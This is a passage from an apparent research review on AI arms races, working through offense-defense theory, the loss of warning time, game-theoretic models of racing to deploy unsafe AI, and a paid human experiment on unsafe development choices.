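The first variable affects arms races through cost. Jervis asked how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar that its rival spends on forces that could attack it. Suppose A adds forces worth 100, and each side can restore its safety by spending half of what the other just spent. B adds 50, A adds 25, and the total approaches 200 as the additions shrink. If each side must instead spend one and a half times what the other just spent, the additions run 100, 150, 225, 338 and keep growing. Richardson's k therefore depends on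 how much it costs to offset what the rival has added.

Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argues that states are worst off when attack is moderately easy, rather than when it is easiest, because they need a lot of arms to deter attacks and any war is long and destructive. When attack is very easy, wars are more likely but tend to be quicker and smaller. If this is right, an AI system that made attack somewhat easier could produce a larger arms build-up than one that made it overwhelmingly easy. Trager's examples include the Mongol invasions and the American Civil War, so applying them to software is speculative.

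The second variable is a problem for frontier AI because a rival can't easily tell whether a model is being used for defence or attack. A model that finds flaws in a defence ministry's own networks can also find them in another country's.

It's less clear whether attack or defence gains more. The ministry knows its own systems and can scan them before anyone else does. But if the scan finds 100 flaws and the staff fix 98 in time, an attacker can still use the other two. Having the newer model may matter more than whether a state is attacking or defending, because a defender with last year's model could miss flaws that its rival finds with the latest one. So even a state that doesn't want to attack anyone has a reason to match its rival, and doing so would cause little harm if it used the model only for patching.

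Telling offensive weapons from defensive ones is an old problem. At the disarmament conferences between the world wars, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis gave the example of anti-aircraft missiles, which can support an attack even though they seem purely defensive because they can be used only against an enemy that comes within range. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences covering the battlefield.

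He still thought people could draw some useful distinctions. A fort, for example, can't invade anybody. The nearest AI equivalent is probably a model on an isolated network with access only to the ministry's own code, where it can't break into foreign systems. But somebody could copy that model to a different network within hours, which nobody can do with a fort. A rival would need to know how the ministry uses the model today and how quickly that could change.

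Another of his tests is whether a state would still want a capability if its rival lacked it. France would not have needed tanks in 1940 if Germany had had none, whereas Germany needed them to break through the French lines whether or not France had any. The test doesn't work well for frontier AI because almost every government would want it for office work and for protecting its networks from criminals, so buying it reveals very little about a government's intentions.

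Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when attack and defence look different and neither has the advantage. With frontier AI, attack and defence largely look alike, so a peaceful government would struggle to prove that it was peaceful, and its rival would have some reason to prepare in case it was hostile.

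### When matching is rational

A state can have a reason to match its rival's build-up and still be wrong to do it. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous*, Glaser (2004) asked whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself and its other vital interests. If the state's circumstances require a build-up, arming is its best policy even though it might provoke a war. An unnecessary build-up makes the state less secure, and Glaser thinks these mistaken races are the ones that make war unnecessarily likely.

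In a 2012 article for GW Research, a university magazine, he called it a "grave mistake" to consider only how powerful each side is. How easily a state can be defended also matters. Distance helps the defender, especially across water, and a state with nuclear weapons can deter a much richer enemy because it can retaliate.

By this standard, the United States and China have less need to match each other than two weak neighbours would. An ocean separates them, both have nuclear weapons, and neither could conquer the other in the six months it might take to install a model. Slow AI deployment could seriously harm one of them in a regional war or a cyber campaign, but it probably wouldn't threaten that country's survival. The main exception would be an AI system that threatened nuclear forces, since those forces are a large part of why either country can safely wait.

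Glaser has accepted elsewhere that arming can be rational when a new technology makes existing weapons obsolete, because the state that led in the old weapons loses its advantage. This is a better argument for acquiring frontier AI than for keeping every new version in permanent use. A state that rushes an unreliable model into service to match its rival becomes readier by the usual measures but less safe.

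His test is for deciding whether matching a rival is wise, and it does not predict whether states will do it. Governments act on the danger they perceive, so one that exaggerates the danger will arm when it shouldn't.

### If only the lead counts

Some people think AI competition leaves no room for Glaser's distinction, because each side cares only about being ahead. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a paper mainly about the cost of checking AI's work, include a short model of this kind. Country i's security is:

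U = mᵢ − ψmⱼ

Here mᵢ is a country's own AI capability, mⱼ is its rival's, and ψ measures how much the country minds its rival being capable. If one country pauses to make its AI safer while the other continues, its relative position gets worse. The model also assumes that alignment work slows capability growth, and it predicts that both countries will cut alignment to the minimum they can get away with.

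In this example with invented numbers, ψ is 1. A country that pauses stays at a capability of 10, and one that races reaches 15. Each country that races also adds 1 to their shared risk of disaster. A's result is listed first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −6, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, −6 | −2, −2 |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

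The result depends on the risk being small. Suppose each racer added 6 to the shared risk. If B paused, A would get −1 by racing and 0 by pausing. If B raced, A would get −12 by racing and −11 by pausing. A should therefore pause whatever B does. Catalini and colleagues reach their bleak conclusion by assuming that governments treat defeat as immediate and misalignment as a problem for later. Some governments may well think this way, but the formula doesn't show that they do.

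The model also has difficulty explaining matching, because in the table A gains exactly 4 by racing whether B races or pauses. B's choice affects how well off A is, but A would race even if it knew that B had stopped. The same is true of the formula, in which an extra unit of A's own capability is always worth one unit of security. So the model can explain why both countries race, but in it neither is responding to the other.

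A model in which rivals match each other needs an extra assumption, such as a large loss that a country suffers only if it falls too far behind. For AI readiness, the best candidate is the loss of warning time.

### The loss of warning time

In 1903 the British army prepared a memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. A railway gets soldiers to the frontier sooner without adding any to the army, so it is a fairly close analogue of AI readiness. According to the memorandum, Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built, while Russia would gain an offensive one if it alone built. If both built, Britain would have wasted its money but would otherwise be no worse off, so the safest choice was to build. Jervis, who quotes the memorandum, notes that it leaves out the possibility that neither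 side would build.

A state can hold back while its rival is slow to arm. Jervis wrote in 1978 that acquiring the offensive weapons needed for an attack almost always takes a fair amount of time, and if the rival can't hide the buildup, a peaceful state can respond while it is under way. States with enough of a margin, he argued, "need not match, or more than match, any others' arms in peacetime".

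Keeping frontier AI permanently ready for deployment removes much of this margin. If a ministry already has a frontier model installed, approved and in daily use, it may be able to switch the model from defence to attack by changing its permissions and instructions. A rival might be unable to detect the change until the attack started.

The argument follows from Betts's test, which compares the time a state needs with the time it has. A state can safely wait if:

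own conversion time ≤ rival's conversion time − time taken to notice

Suppose A and B are rivals. B needs 180 days to get its AI ready for an attack, and A would notice after 30, which leaves A 150 days to respond. If A needs 120 days to get its own AI ready, it can wait for that warning before buying chips. Now suppose B cuts its time to two days. A probably won't learn of B's decision until the attack begins, and it will still need 120 days. Cutting that to 60 would shorten the period in which A is exposed, but A still couldn't wait for a warning, so it would have to prepare in advance.

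Even then, A should stay permanently ready only if that costs less than the average loss from waiting. Suppose permanent readiness costs A 5 a year, being caught unready would mean a loss of 400, and there is a 2% chance each year of a crisis in which this matters. If A has enough warning to get ready in time for three crises out of four, the average loss from waiting is 0.02 × 0.25 × 400 = 2 a year, so it should wait. Without warning, the average loss is 0.02 × 400 = 8 a year, so it should stay ready. But if the chance of a crisis is only 1%, the average loss without warning is 4 a year, and A should wait.

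Those numbers are invented, but they show that the argument depends on the damage coming quickly, before A can catch up. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb believed that the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. People will probably disagree about AI in much the same way, with less experience to draw on.

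For matching to make sense, A's own AI also has to be the best remedy. A could instead prepare backups, manual procedures and isolated networks, which might limit the damage for far less money. If they halved the loss from 400 to 200, the average loss from waiting without warning would fall from 8 to 4, and A would again do better not to match.

Finally, A has to believe that B is ready. A could easily miss real readiness and not respond, or respond to readiness that B doesn't have. Jervis argued that when attack has the advantage and wars are short, states can't safely wait for unambiguous evidence. Trump's June memorandum, which asserted without examples that America's competitors were already using military AI, shows that a government may need little evidence to justify moving faster.

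The loss of warning time seems to be the strongest reason to expect matching, but it predicts only limited matching. Once A can also act at once, it has no more warning time to lose and can stop. It would have to go further only if each new model created a danger that the previous one couldn't handle. Losing warning time can also tempt a state to attack first, which is a different danger from matching.

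### Other reasons for a build-up

States may get AI ready without thinking much about each other. Dieter Senghaas, a German peace researcher quoted by Smith, called the idea that arms races consist of action and reaction "at least highly dubious, if not completely false". He thought each country's own armaments policy drove its build-up.

Domestic lobbies are one possible cause. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a growing coalition of arms manufacturers, defence contractors and AI companies. Permanent readiness suits these companies because a model in daily use brings in steady revenue, whereas one in reserve may not. But the Pentagon's expulsion of Anthropic suggests that suppliers don't always get what they want. Lobbyists also have good reason to talk about China, so an official document's mention of a rival is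 weak evidence that the rival caused the policy.

Commercial supply is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Private companies develop frontier AI mainly for other customers, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. Hegseth's 30-day clock starts when Google releases a new Gemini, even if China has done nothing, and doesn't start when China fields a new system. Competition with China could still explain why the Pentagon has such a rule, even though commercial releases trigger it.

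Prestige could matter too. In 1930 a French spokesman said that security included "the maintenance of the world's respect" for a nation. A government that wants respect can get it from a big launch or a large number of users, even if half the system doesn't work.

The remaining possibility is parallel modernisation, which a shared worry about a third state could cause as easily as a new product.

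It's very difficult to tell which of these explanations is right from growth alone. In Richardson's model with a reaction of 0.8, doubling the grievance terms from 1 to 2 raises the final level from 5 to 10. Raising the reaction to 0.9 instead has the same effect. An observer who saw only the result couldn't tell whether the states had become more sensitive to each other or had found a useful new product. Smith calls this an identification problem, and it has troubled research on arms races for decades.

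The explanations do predict different details:

| Explanation | What sets off an increase | What else we should see |
|---|---|---|
| Lost warning time | News that the rival can act sooner | Spare chips, drills and standing approvals for the tasks where the rival is a threat |
| Domestic lobbies | Budgets and contract renewals | Spending that continues when the rival slows down |
| Commercial supply | The release of a better model | Countries with no military rival adopting it about as quickly |
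| Prestige | Summits, anniversaries and rivals' publicity | Prominent launches and neglect of the parts nobody sees |
| Parallel modernisation | A new technology or a third state | Both sides moving together, with neither regularly following the other |

Timing alone can make one country seem to be matching another when both are responding to the same new model. For example, if a company released a model and the United States deployed it after 30 days and China after 45, China would seem to have followed the United States by 15 days. To detect matching, researchers would need cases where one side became readier when no important new model had come out.

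The most useful evidence would be a change in one state's readiness for reasons unrelated to its rival. The Pentagon's removal of Claude looks like such a case, since the cause was a contract dispute with an American company. If Chinese forces were matching American readiness, they should have felt slightly less pressure afterwards. That effect may be too small to find because the Pentagon had other suppliers, and outsiders know too little about Chinese forces to measure it. A large, visible increase in readiness would be a better test, especially if intelligence records later showed when the rival found out.

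Researchers would also need to decide in advance what to measure. They could count users, chips, contracts or days of delay, and Smith warns that with this much freedom they can keep trying combinations until one confirms what they already believed.

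## When do models predict that rivals will deploy too early?

Two rivals who both want to be first may deploy an AI system before it is safe enough. Deployment counts as too early here if all the players could expect to do better by waiting longer or taking more care.

The evidence on this question consists of mathematical models. Most of them concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most or all of the mental work humans do, rather than routine upgrades to government systems. Nobody has fitted the models to data on real deployments, so their conclusions rest on their assumptions, some of which fit permanently ready AI much better than others.

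### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

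A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.6, their enmity is 0.5, and both know all of this. If both choose full safety, A wins and B gets a payoff of 0.5. But B could cut its safety to just under 0.7, overtake A and get almost 0.7, so A has to cut its safety too. A can stop at 0.6, because B could then win only by cutting its safety below 0.3. That would give B slightly less than 0.3, while letting A win gives it 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. So A still wins, as it would have if both had chosen full safety, but now with a 40% chance of disaster.

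When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by the teams' enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A smaller gap therefore makes disaster more likely. If the gap in the example were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the chance of disaster would be 80%.

More teams make the race riskier in most cases, because the second-best team is likely to be closer to the best. More information can also make it riskier. These are the average chances of disaster from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues when μ is 2 and enmity is 1:

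| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, two strong teams with similar capabilities will also take big risks. Public information can therefore be more dangerous, but with two teams, a μ of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know both teams' capabilities.

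The result depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins, which makes it worthwhile to sacrifice safety for even a tiny lead. It also depends on the assumption that safety work always slows a team down, but a test that catches a serious fault early may save months of repairs.

Permanent readiness would work like extra capability in this model, because a team that can deploy at once finishes sooner without skipping tests. Suppose it adds 0.2 to a team's capability in the two-team example. If only the leader has it, the gap grows to 0.5 and the leader can maintain full safety. If only the laggard has it, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 80%. If both have it, the chance is again 40%. Matching a ready leader is therefore dangerous in this model, because it narrows the gap that had allowed the leader to be careful.

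### When a small lead may not be enough

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this setup but added luck. Their players are two states, and the one with the better score only probably wins:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The decisiveness of the race, m, determines how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50.

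Risk usually rises with decisiveness, because a state has little reason to give up safety for a lead that may not help it. Decisiveness also determines whether secrecy is dangerous. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was safer than private information when decisiveness (m) was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Publishing capabilities helps when luck matters a lot, because a state that is far behind can see that it should give up. When luck hardly matters, two close rivals can see from the published information that a small cut in safety could win the race.

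They illustrate this with four historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | South Africa's nuclear programme, low risk | The race for long-range missiles in the 1950s, high risk |
| **Public information** | The space race after Sputnik, high risk | States that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, low risk |

The missile case is the most persuasive. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force believed them and expected hundreds of Soviet missiles by 1959. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The South African case is weaker, because the rivals in the account are the two superpowers and South Africa was not close behind either. Even persuasive cases couldn't test the model, because there is only one in each box.

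In the basic version, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which the loser's carelessness adds to the risk, as it would if both states were testing dangerous systems. Each state then takes less care, because its own effort has less effect on the overall risk. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and both contribute equally to the risk, each chooses a safety level 45% lower than in the basic version, unless both chose the maximum there.

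Permanent readiness probably makes a small lead in a race more decisive. Suppose A finishes a model ten days before B, and each then needs between 0 and 200 days to get its model approved and installed, with every delay equally likely. A will deploy first only about 55% of the time. If both can install a model within two days, A will always deploy first. If A gained its ten-day lead by skipping tests, doing so raised its chance of deploying first by only about five percentage points in the first case, but guaranteed it in the second.

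Outsiders see little of a state's readiness, so AI is closer to the private-information case, which is the safer one in this model when decisiveness is high. The missile race is a reason not to rely on that result, since a state that can't see how ready its rival is may wrongly believe it is far behind.

### Careful developers who lose anyway

In the models so far, players work out their best choice in advance. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well. It simulates 100 developers who meet in pairs and race over a series of rounds for a large prize. Safe developers pay for precautions. Unsafe developers skip them and work faster, but they risk a setback that wipes out their winnings, and a monitor may catch them. Conditional developers start safely and then copy what their opponent did in the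 previous round.

When the race is short, the prize matters far more than the income from each round. Suppose unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast and have a 60% chance of a setback. The model counts winnings per round, so finishing sooner is worth more. If a safe developer who wins alone gets 100 per round, an unsafe developer who wins alone gets 0.4 × 1.5 × 100 = 60 on average:

| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
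|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| **A is unsafe** | 60, 0 | 30, 30 |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones, but an unsafe developer always does better than a safe opponent. A developer equally likely to meet either kind gets an average payoff of 25 if it is safe and 45 if it is unsafe, so unsafe behaviour spreads.

Developers end up being unsafe, although they would all gain from being safe, when the chance of a setback is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), where s is the speed of an unsafe developer. At a speed of 1.5, this range is 33% to 78%. Above it, safe behaviour spreads on its own, and below it, speed is better for everyone in the race.

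The conditional developers make little difference in a short race because they start safely against an unsafe opponent, fall behind in the first round and never catch up. Adding more developers raises the chance that at least one is unsafe and wins.

In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the distant prize, and safe and conditional developers usually do best. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races. But they count only the benefits to developers, so this advice could be badly wrong if a failure hurt the public. When they assumed that developers share the setbacks, the thresholds for short races stayed the same. Other researchers have since had people play a version of this game.

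In this model, the effect of readiness depends on which step it shortens. Suppose a ministry needs 120 days to build a system, 60 to test it and 120 to install it. Skipping the tests cuts the total from 300 days to 240, which makes the ministry 1.25 times as fast. If it has already done the installation work, skipping the tests cuts the remaining time from 180 days to 120, which makes it 1.5 times as fast. Safe behaviour spreads when the chance of a setback is above a threshold, and installing in advance raises that threshold from 73% to 78%. If the chance of a setback is 75%, careful developers who would otherwise have won now lose.

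If the ministry also prepared its test range in advance and cut testing from 60 days to 10, skipping the tests would save little time, and the threshold would fall to 69%. So a state that wants to be ready without encouraging recklessness should probably spend on faster testing as well as faster installation.

### Why a bigger disaster may not deter anyone

Models differ on whether rivals take more care when a disaster would do more harm. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, raising the harm from a disaster never lowers average safety and may increase it. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached the opposite conclusion with a preemption game, in which each player chooses when to move and fears that the other will move first.

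Tan's players are two states developing AGI. Both know its current value, V, which changes as the technology develops. Deploying it costs I. It works safely with probability π, and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each state D. The chance of safety rises with the time spent on research, but more slowly as the easy problems run out. In the basic case the winner takes everything, so the payoffs are:

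first mover: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second mover: −(1 − π)D

The second mover gets none of the benefits but suffers just as much from a disaster. A state will go first once this is at least as good as going second. At the threshold the two payoffs are equal:

πV − (1 − π)D − I = −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is on both sides, so it cancels, leaving πV = I. A state therefore deploys once V reaches I/π, however large D is.

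With π = 0.8 and I = 10, that threshold is 12.5. But a state that deploys gains in expectation only if πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D. If D is 200, V must be above (10 + 40) ÷ 0.8 = 62.5. For the two states together to gain, V must be above 112.5, because the expected loss from disaster counts twice.

| Cost of disaster to each state | A state deploys from | Deploying is worthwhile for that state from | Deploying is worthwhile for both together from |
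|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 112.5 |
| 400 | 12.5 | 112.5 | 212.5 |

Tan calls the gap between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of a disaster widens it from 50 to 100, because caution becomes more valuable but neither state becomes more cautious. (One formula in the paper has the two thresholds the wrong way round, which makes the gap negative, but the conclusion is correct.)

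If V is 40, the first mover can expect 32 − 40 − 10 = −18 and the second mover −40. Moving first loses less than moving second, but both states would get 0 if neither deployed.

Tan places the current race between the United States and China in this region, but doesn't estimate V, π, I or D. The model shows that such a region can exist, but that isn't much evidence that anyone is in it. Tan also expects a smaller AI disaster to do little to slow the race, because it would mainly change people's beliefs about D.

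### If the rival might also wait

The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if one state waits, its rival deploys. The comparison leaves out the possibility that both hold back, which would give each of them 0.

Tan compares this with a nuclear standoff, where waiting does keep a state alive. If the second mover's payoff is 0, the disaster no longer cancels out, and the threshold for a first strike rises with the damage a war would do. Changing only the assumption about waiting raises the threshold from 12.5 to 62.5.

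*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race in which both sides can hold back. Two countries choose at the same time between careful and accelerated development. Whoever gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country is first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents the harm from a disaster.

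Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. With a disaster cost of 10, accelerating is better whatever the other country does (70 against 60 if it is careful, 50 against 30 if it accelerates). This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 30, the payoffs change:

| | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 is careful** | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

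Now neither country gains by accelerating alone. In general, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when c is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 20 in this example. Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, so this is a trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* describes the race for superintelligence in the same way. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also found that catastrophic risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

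The two results are more compatible than they first appear. In the right-hand column of the table, where the rival accelerates, both of Country 1's payoffs include the same disaster cost. Raising c from 30 to 300 would change both payoffs by the same amount and would not affect the choice, which is Tan's cancellation. The cancellation disappears in the left-hand column, where Country 1 can avoid the disaster by being careful.

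In the example, Country 1 should be careful if it thinks the chance that Country 2 will be careful is more than 20/c. That threshold is two in three if c is 30 and one in five if c is 100, so the larger the disaster, the less confident Country 1 needs to be that Country 2 will be careful.

The same change can be made to Tan's game. Suppose that if one state waits, there is a probability q that its rival waits too and nobody deploys. The threshold becomes (I + q(1 − π)D) ÷ π:

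| Chance that the rival also waits | A state deploys from (D = 200) | A state deploys from (D = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 100% | 62.5 | 112.5 |

The size of the disaster matters in every row except the top one. Tan replies to Abraham and colleagues that they describe the situation before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way the rival accelerates by default. This could be true in the last weeks before a deployment that both sides think will be decisive. But it is a strong claim about earlier decisions, such as whether to keep a model permanently installed, because a government usually can't be certain what its rival will do.

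Abraham and colleagues also modelled a race with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and countries earn something from ordinary AI along the way. In this model, a country has much less reason to rush if it thinks AGI is far away. Suppose the disaster cost is 10, which would make a single-decision race a prisoner's dilemma, and each country sticks to one strategy throughout. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable only if careful development earns at least 10 more per round than accelerating while the other country holds back. If the chance is 10%, an extra 1.1 per round is enough.

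### Other ways waiting could help

Even if the rival is certain to deploy, waiting can reduce the risk. In Tan's model safety improves with time, but both payoffs use the same chance of success, π, which assumes that the rival would deploy at the same moment. Suppose the rival would instead deploy a month later, and its chance of success would rise from 80% to 85%. If a disaster costs 200, the expected loss from disaster falls from 40 to 30, and a state should deploy only if V is above 25. If a disaster costs 400, V must be above 37.5, so the threshold again depends on the cost of a disaster.

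Tan's game also ends with the first deployment. In practice, both states are likely to deploy their own systems. If each system has an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 36%. A state that stays out while its rival deploys cuts this to 20%.

Waiting can make things worse, though, if the rival is more careless. Tan calls the benefit of keeping a careless rival from going first the "saviour premium". If a state believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 78%, its threshold for deploying is 7.5 when the harm from a disaster is set at 200, but only 2.5 when the harm is set at 400, so greater fear of disaster makes it deploy sooner. The state only has to believe that its own system is safer, and two rivals can each believe this.

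The disaster also has to hurt both sides equally. This is plausible for an AI system that escapes human control, but not for most military accidents. Iraq did not share the loss when American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. If a failure harms only the state that deploys, the second mover loses nothing, and the threshold in Tan's example returns to 62.5. A defence ministry deciding whether to rush a model into targeting therefore already has a selfish reason to be careful, as long as it knows how likely the model is to fail.

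### Does the winner take everything?

Tan assumes that the first state to deploy AGI would dominate the other economically and militarily. That may be right for AGI, but it clearly isn't for the models that states keep ready today. The Pentagon's use of Claude did not stop Chinese military units from seeking systems built on DeepSeek. Abraham and colleagues point out that the second mover could even have an advantage if it can learn from the leader's work.

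If the loser receives a share S of the benefits, a state's threshold for deploying in Tan's model is I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π). A share of 20% raises the threshold from 12.5 to only about 21. The threshold reaches the level that is best for both states together when S is (1 − π)D ÷ (I + 2(1 − π)D). When D is 200, that share is 44% and the threshold is 112.5. So the loser would have to do nearly as well as the winner, not just receive some of the benefits, before the model stopped predicting early deployment.

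*Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the model predicts that the laggard won't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

One of Tan's two remedies is prize-sharing, in which the states could agree in advance that the winner will give the other a large part of the gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a related agreement between companies, in which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. It uses the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the agreement has the same effect as lower enmity. In the two-team example, if the winner must give away half its profits and both teams value the causes as much as their own success, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25. This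 is less than the gap of 0.3, so the leader chooses full safety and the chance of disaster falls from 40% to zero.

The difficulty is getting the winner to pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a huge windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. The problem is worse between states, because if AGI let one state dominate the other, the loser would have no way to collect.

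Tan's other remedy is a liability that only the first mover pays. It appears on only one side of the equation, so it doesn't cancel. A liability of 2D, or 400 in the example, raises the threshold to 112.5, and one of 100 raises it to 37.5. Nobody could collect after a global catastrophe, so states would have to deposit the money in advance and would lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate.

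In Tan's formula, a state pays only if its system turns out to be unsafe, which happens 20% of the time. Under the proposed deposit, a state that deploys without a certificate loses the money whether or not anything goes wrong. Losing 80 for sure has the same effect on its decision as a 20% chance of losing 400, so the deposit could be a fifth of the amount in the formula. Tan accepts that the full amount would be impossibly large if D stood for the end of civilisation, and so would a fifth of it. For smaller disasters, the deposit might be affordable. But no authority could make the United States or China pay it, so liability looks more useful for companies than for governments.

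### What readiness does to the decision to go first

Readiness lowers I, the remaining cost of deployment, because a state has already paid for the chips, connections and training before it decides. If I falls from 10 to 2 in Tan's example, a state deploys once the technology's value reaches 2.5 instead of 12.5. The value at which deployment is worthwhile also falls, from 62.5 to 52.5, so the gap stays at 50. Readiness makes premature deployment possible sooner, when the technology is less valuable, but it doesn't widen the range of values over which deployment is premature.

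Readiness does widen that range if it shortens safety research. Suppose 12 months of research give an 80% chance of safety. On Tan's learning curve, nine months give 70%. The value at which a state deploys rises only slightly, from 12.5 to about 14, but deployment is now worthwhile for that state only at values of about 100 or more. Removing paperwork and removing three months of testing can look the same on a chart of deployment times, even though they affect this range very differently.

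Readiness may also make states less afraid of going second. Suppose that a state loses 1 for every day that its rival has a working system and it doesn't. If it needs 174 days to respond, like the defence ministry that had no chips on its secret network, it loses 174. If it can respond in two days, it loses only 2 and can tolerate its rival going first. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, this would narrow the difference between A and B. If they were 70 and 50 instead of 100 and 20, a disaster loss of just over 5, instead of 20, would be enough to make restraint stable.

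But if readiness means that an accelerating country almost always beats a careful one, x falls. With the original prizes and an x of 0.05, the disaster cost would have to be above 36. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly the first mover's advantage becomes permanent. Two states that can both respond in days have little reason to rush if that takes months, but if it takes hours, even a response within two days would come too late.

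## How do people and AI agents behave in experimental races?

When people play a simplified AI race for money, they tend to take more risks after their rival has taken one. Language models in simulated crises often arm and threaten each other, but their choices vary greatly with the model and how the researchers describe the situation. These experiments provide evidence of actual behaviour, which the mathematical models lack, but the evidence about readiness is only indirect because none of the experiments seems to have changed how soon a player could use its AI.

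### A race for £2

The Anh Han, who helped devise the evolutionary model of safe and unsafe developers, later tested a version of it on people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338.

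The players competed in pairs, each running a company. In every round both chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development:

| Own choice | Steps forward | Pay if the rival is Safe | Pay if the rival is Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race should last nine rounds and players couldn't tell when it would end. The player with more steps won a prize of 100, worth £2, and players who tied shared it.

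A winner who had chosen Unsafe in any round could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers kept their pay from each round and faced no setback.

Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 60%. If both players always choose Safe, each earns 9 from the rounds and 50 from the prize, for a total of 59. If player A chooses Unsafe once and player B always chooses Safe, A finishes with 9.5 steps to B's 9 and wins the whole prize. A earns 8 + 2.4 + 100 = 110.4, with a 6.7% chance of losing it all, so its expected payoff is about 103. B gets 8.6.

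| A's Unsafe rounds | B's Unsafe rounds | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 59 | 59 |
| 1 | 0 | 103 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 56 | 56 |
| 1 | 2 | 9.6 | 96.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 27.2 | 27.2 |

A lead of half a step, or about 6%, is enough to win the whole prize. If A takes that lead, B can tie by being Unsafe once or win by being Unsafe twice, which gives A a reason to be Unsafe more often. Each player gains by being Unsafe in one more round than the rival, up to nine rounds. If both reach nine, each ends up with less than half of what they would have had if both had stayed Safe.

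The prize rule causes this. If the players instead divided the 100 in proportion to their steps, A could expect 57.6 from playing one Unsafe round, slightly less than the 59 it gets by staying Safe. Small leads are dangerous in this game because even a small lead wins the whole prize, as in the race models where the highest score always wins.

### What players responded to

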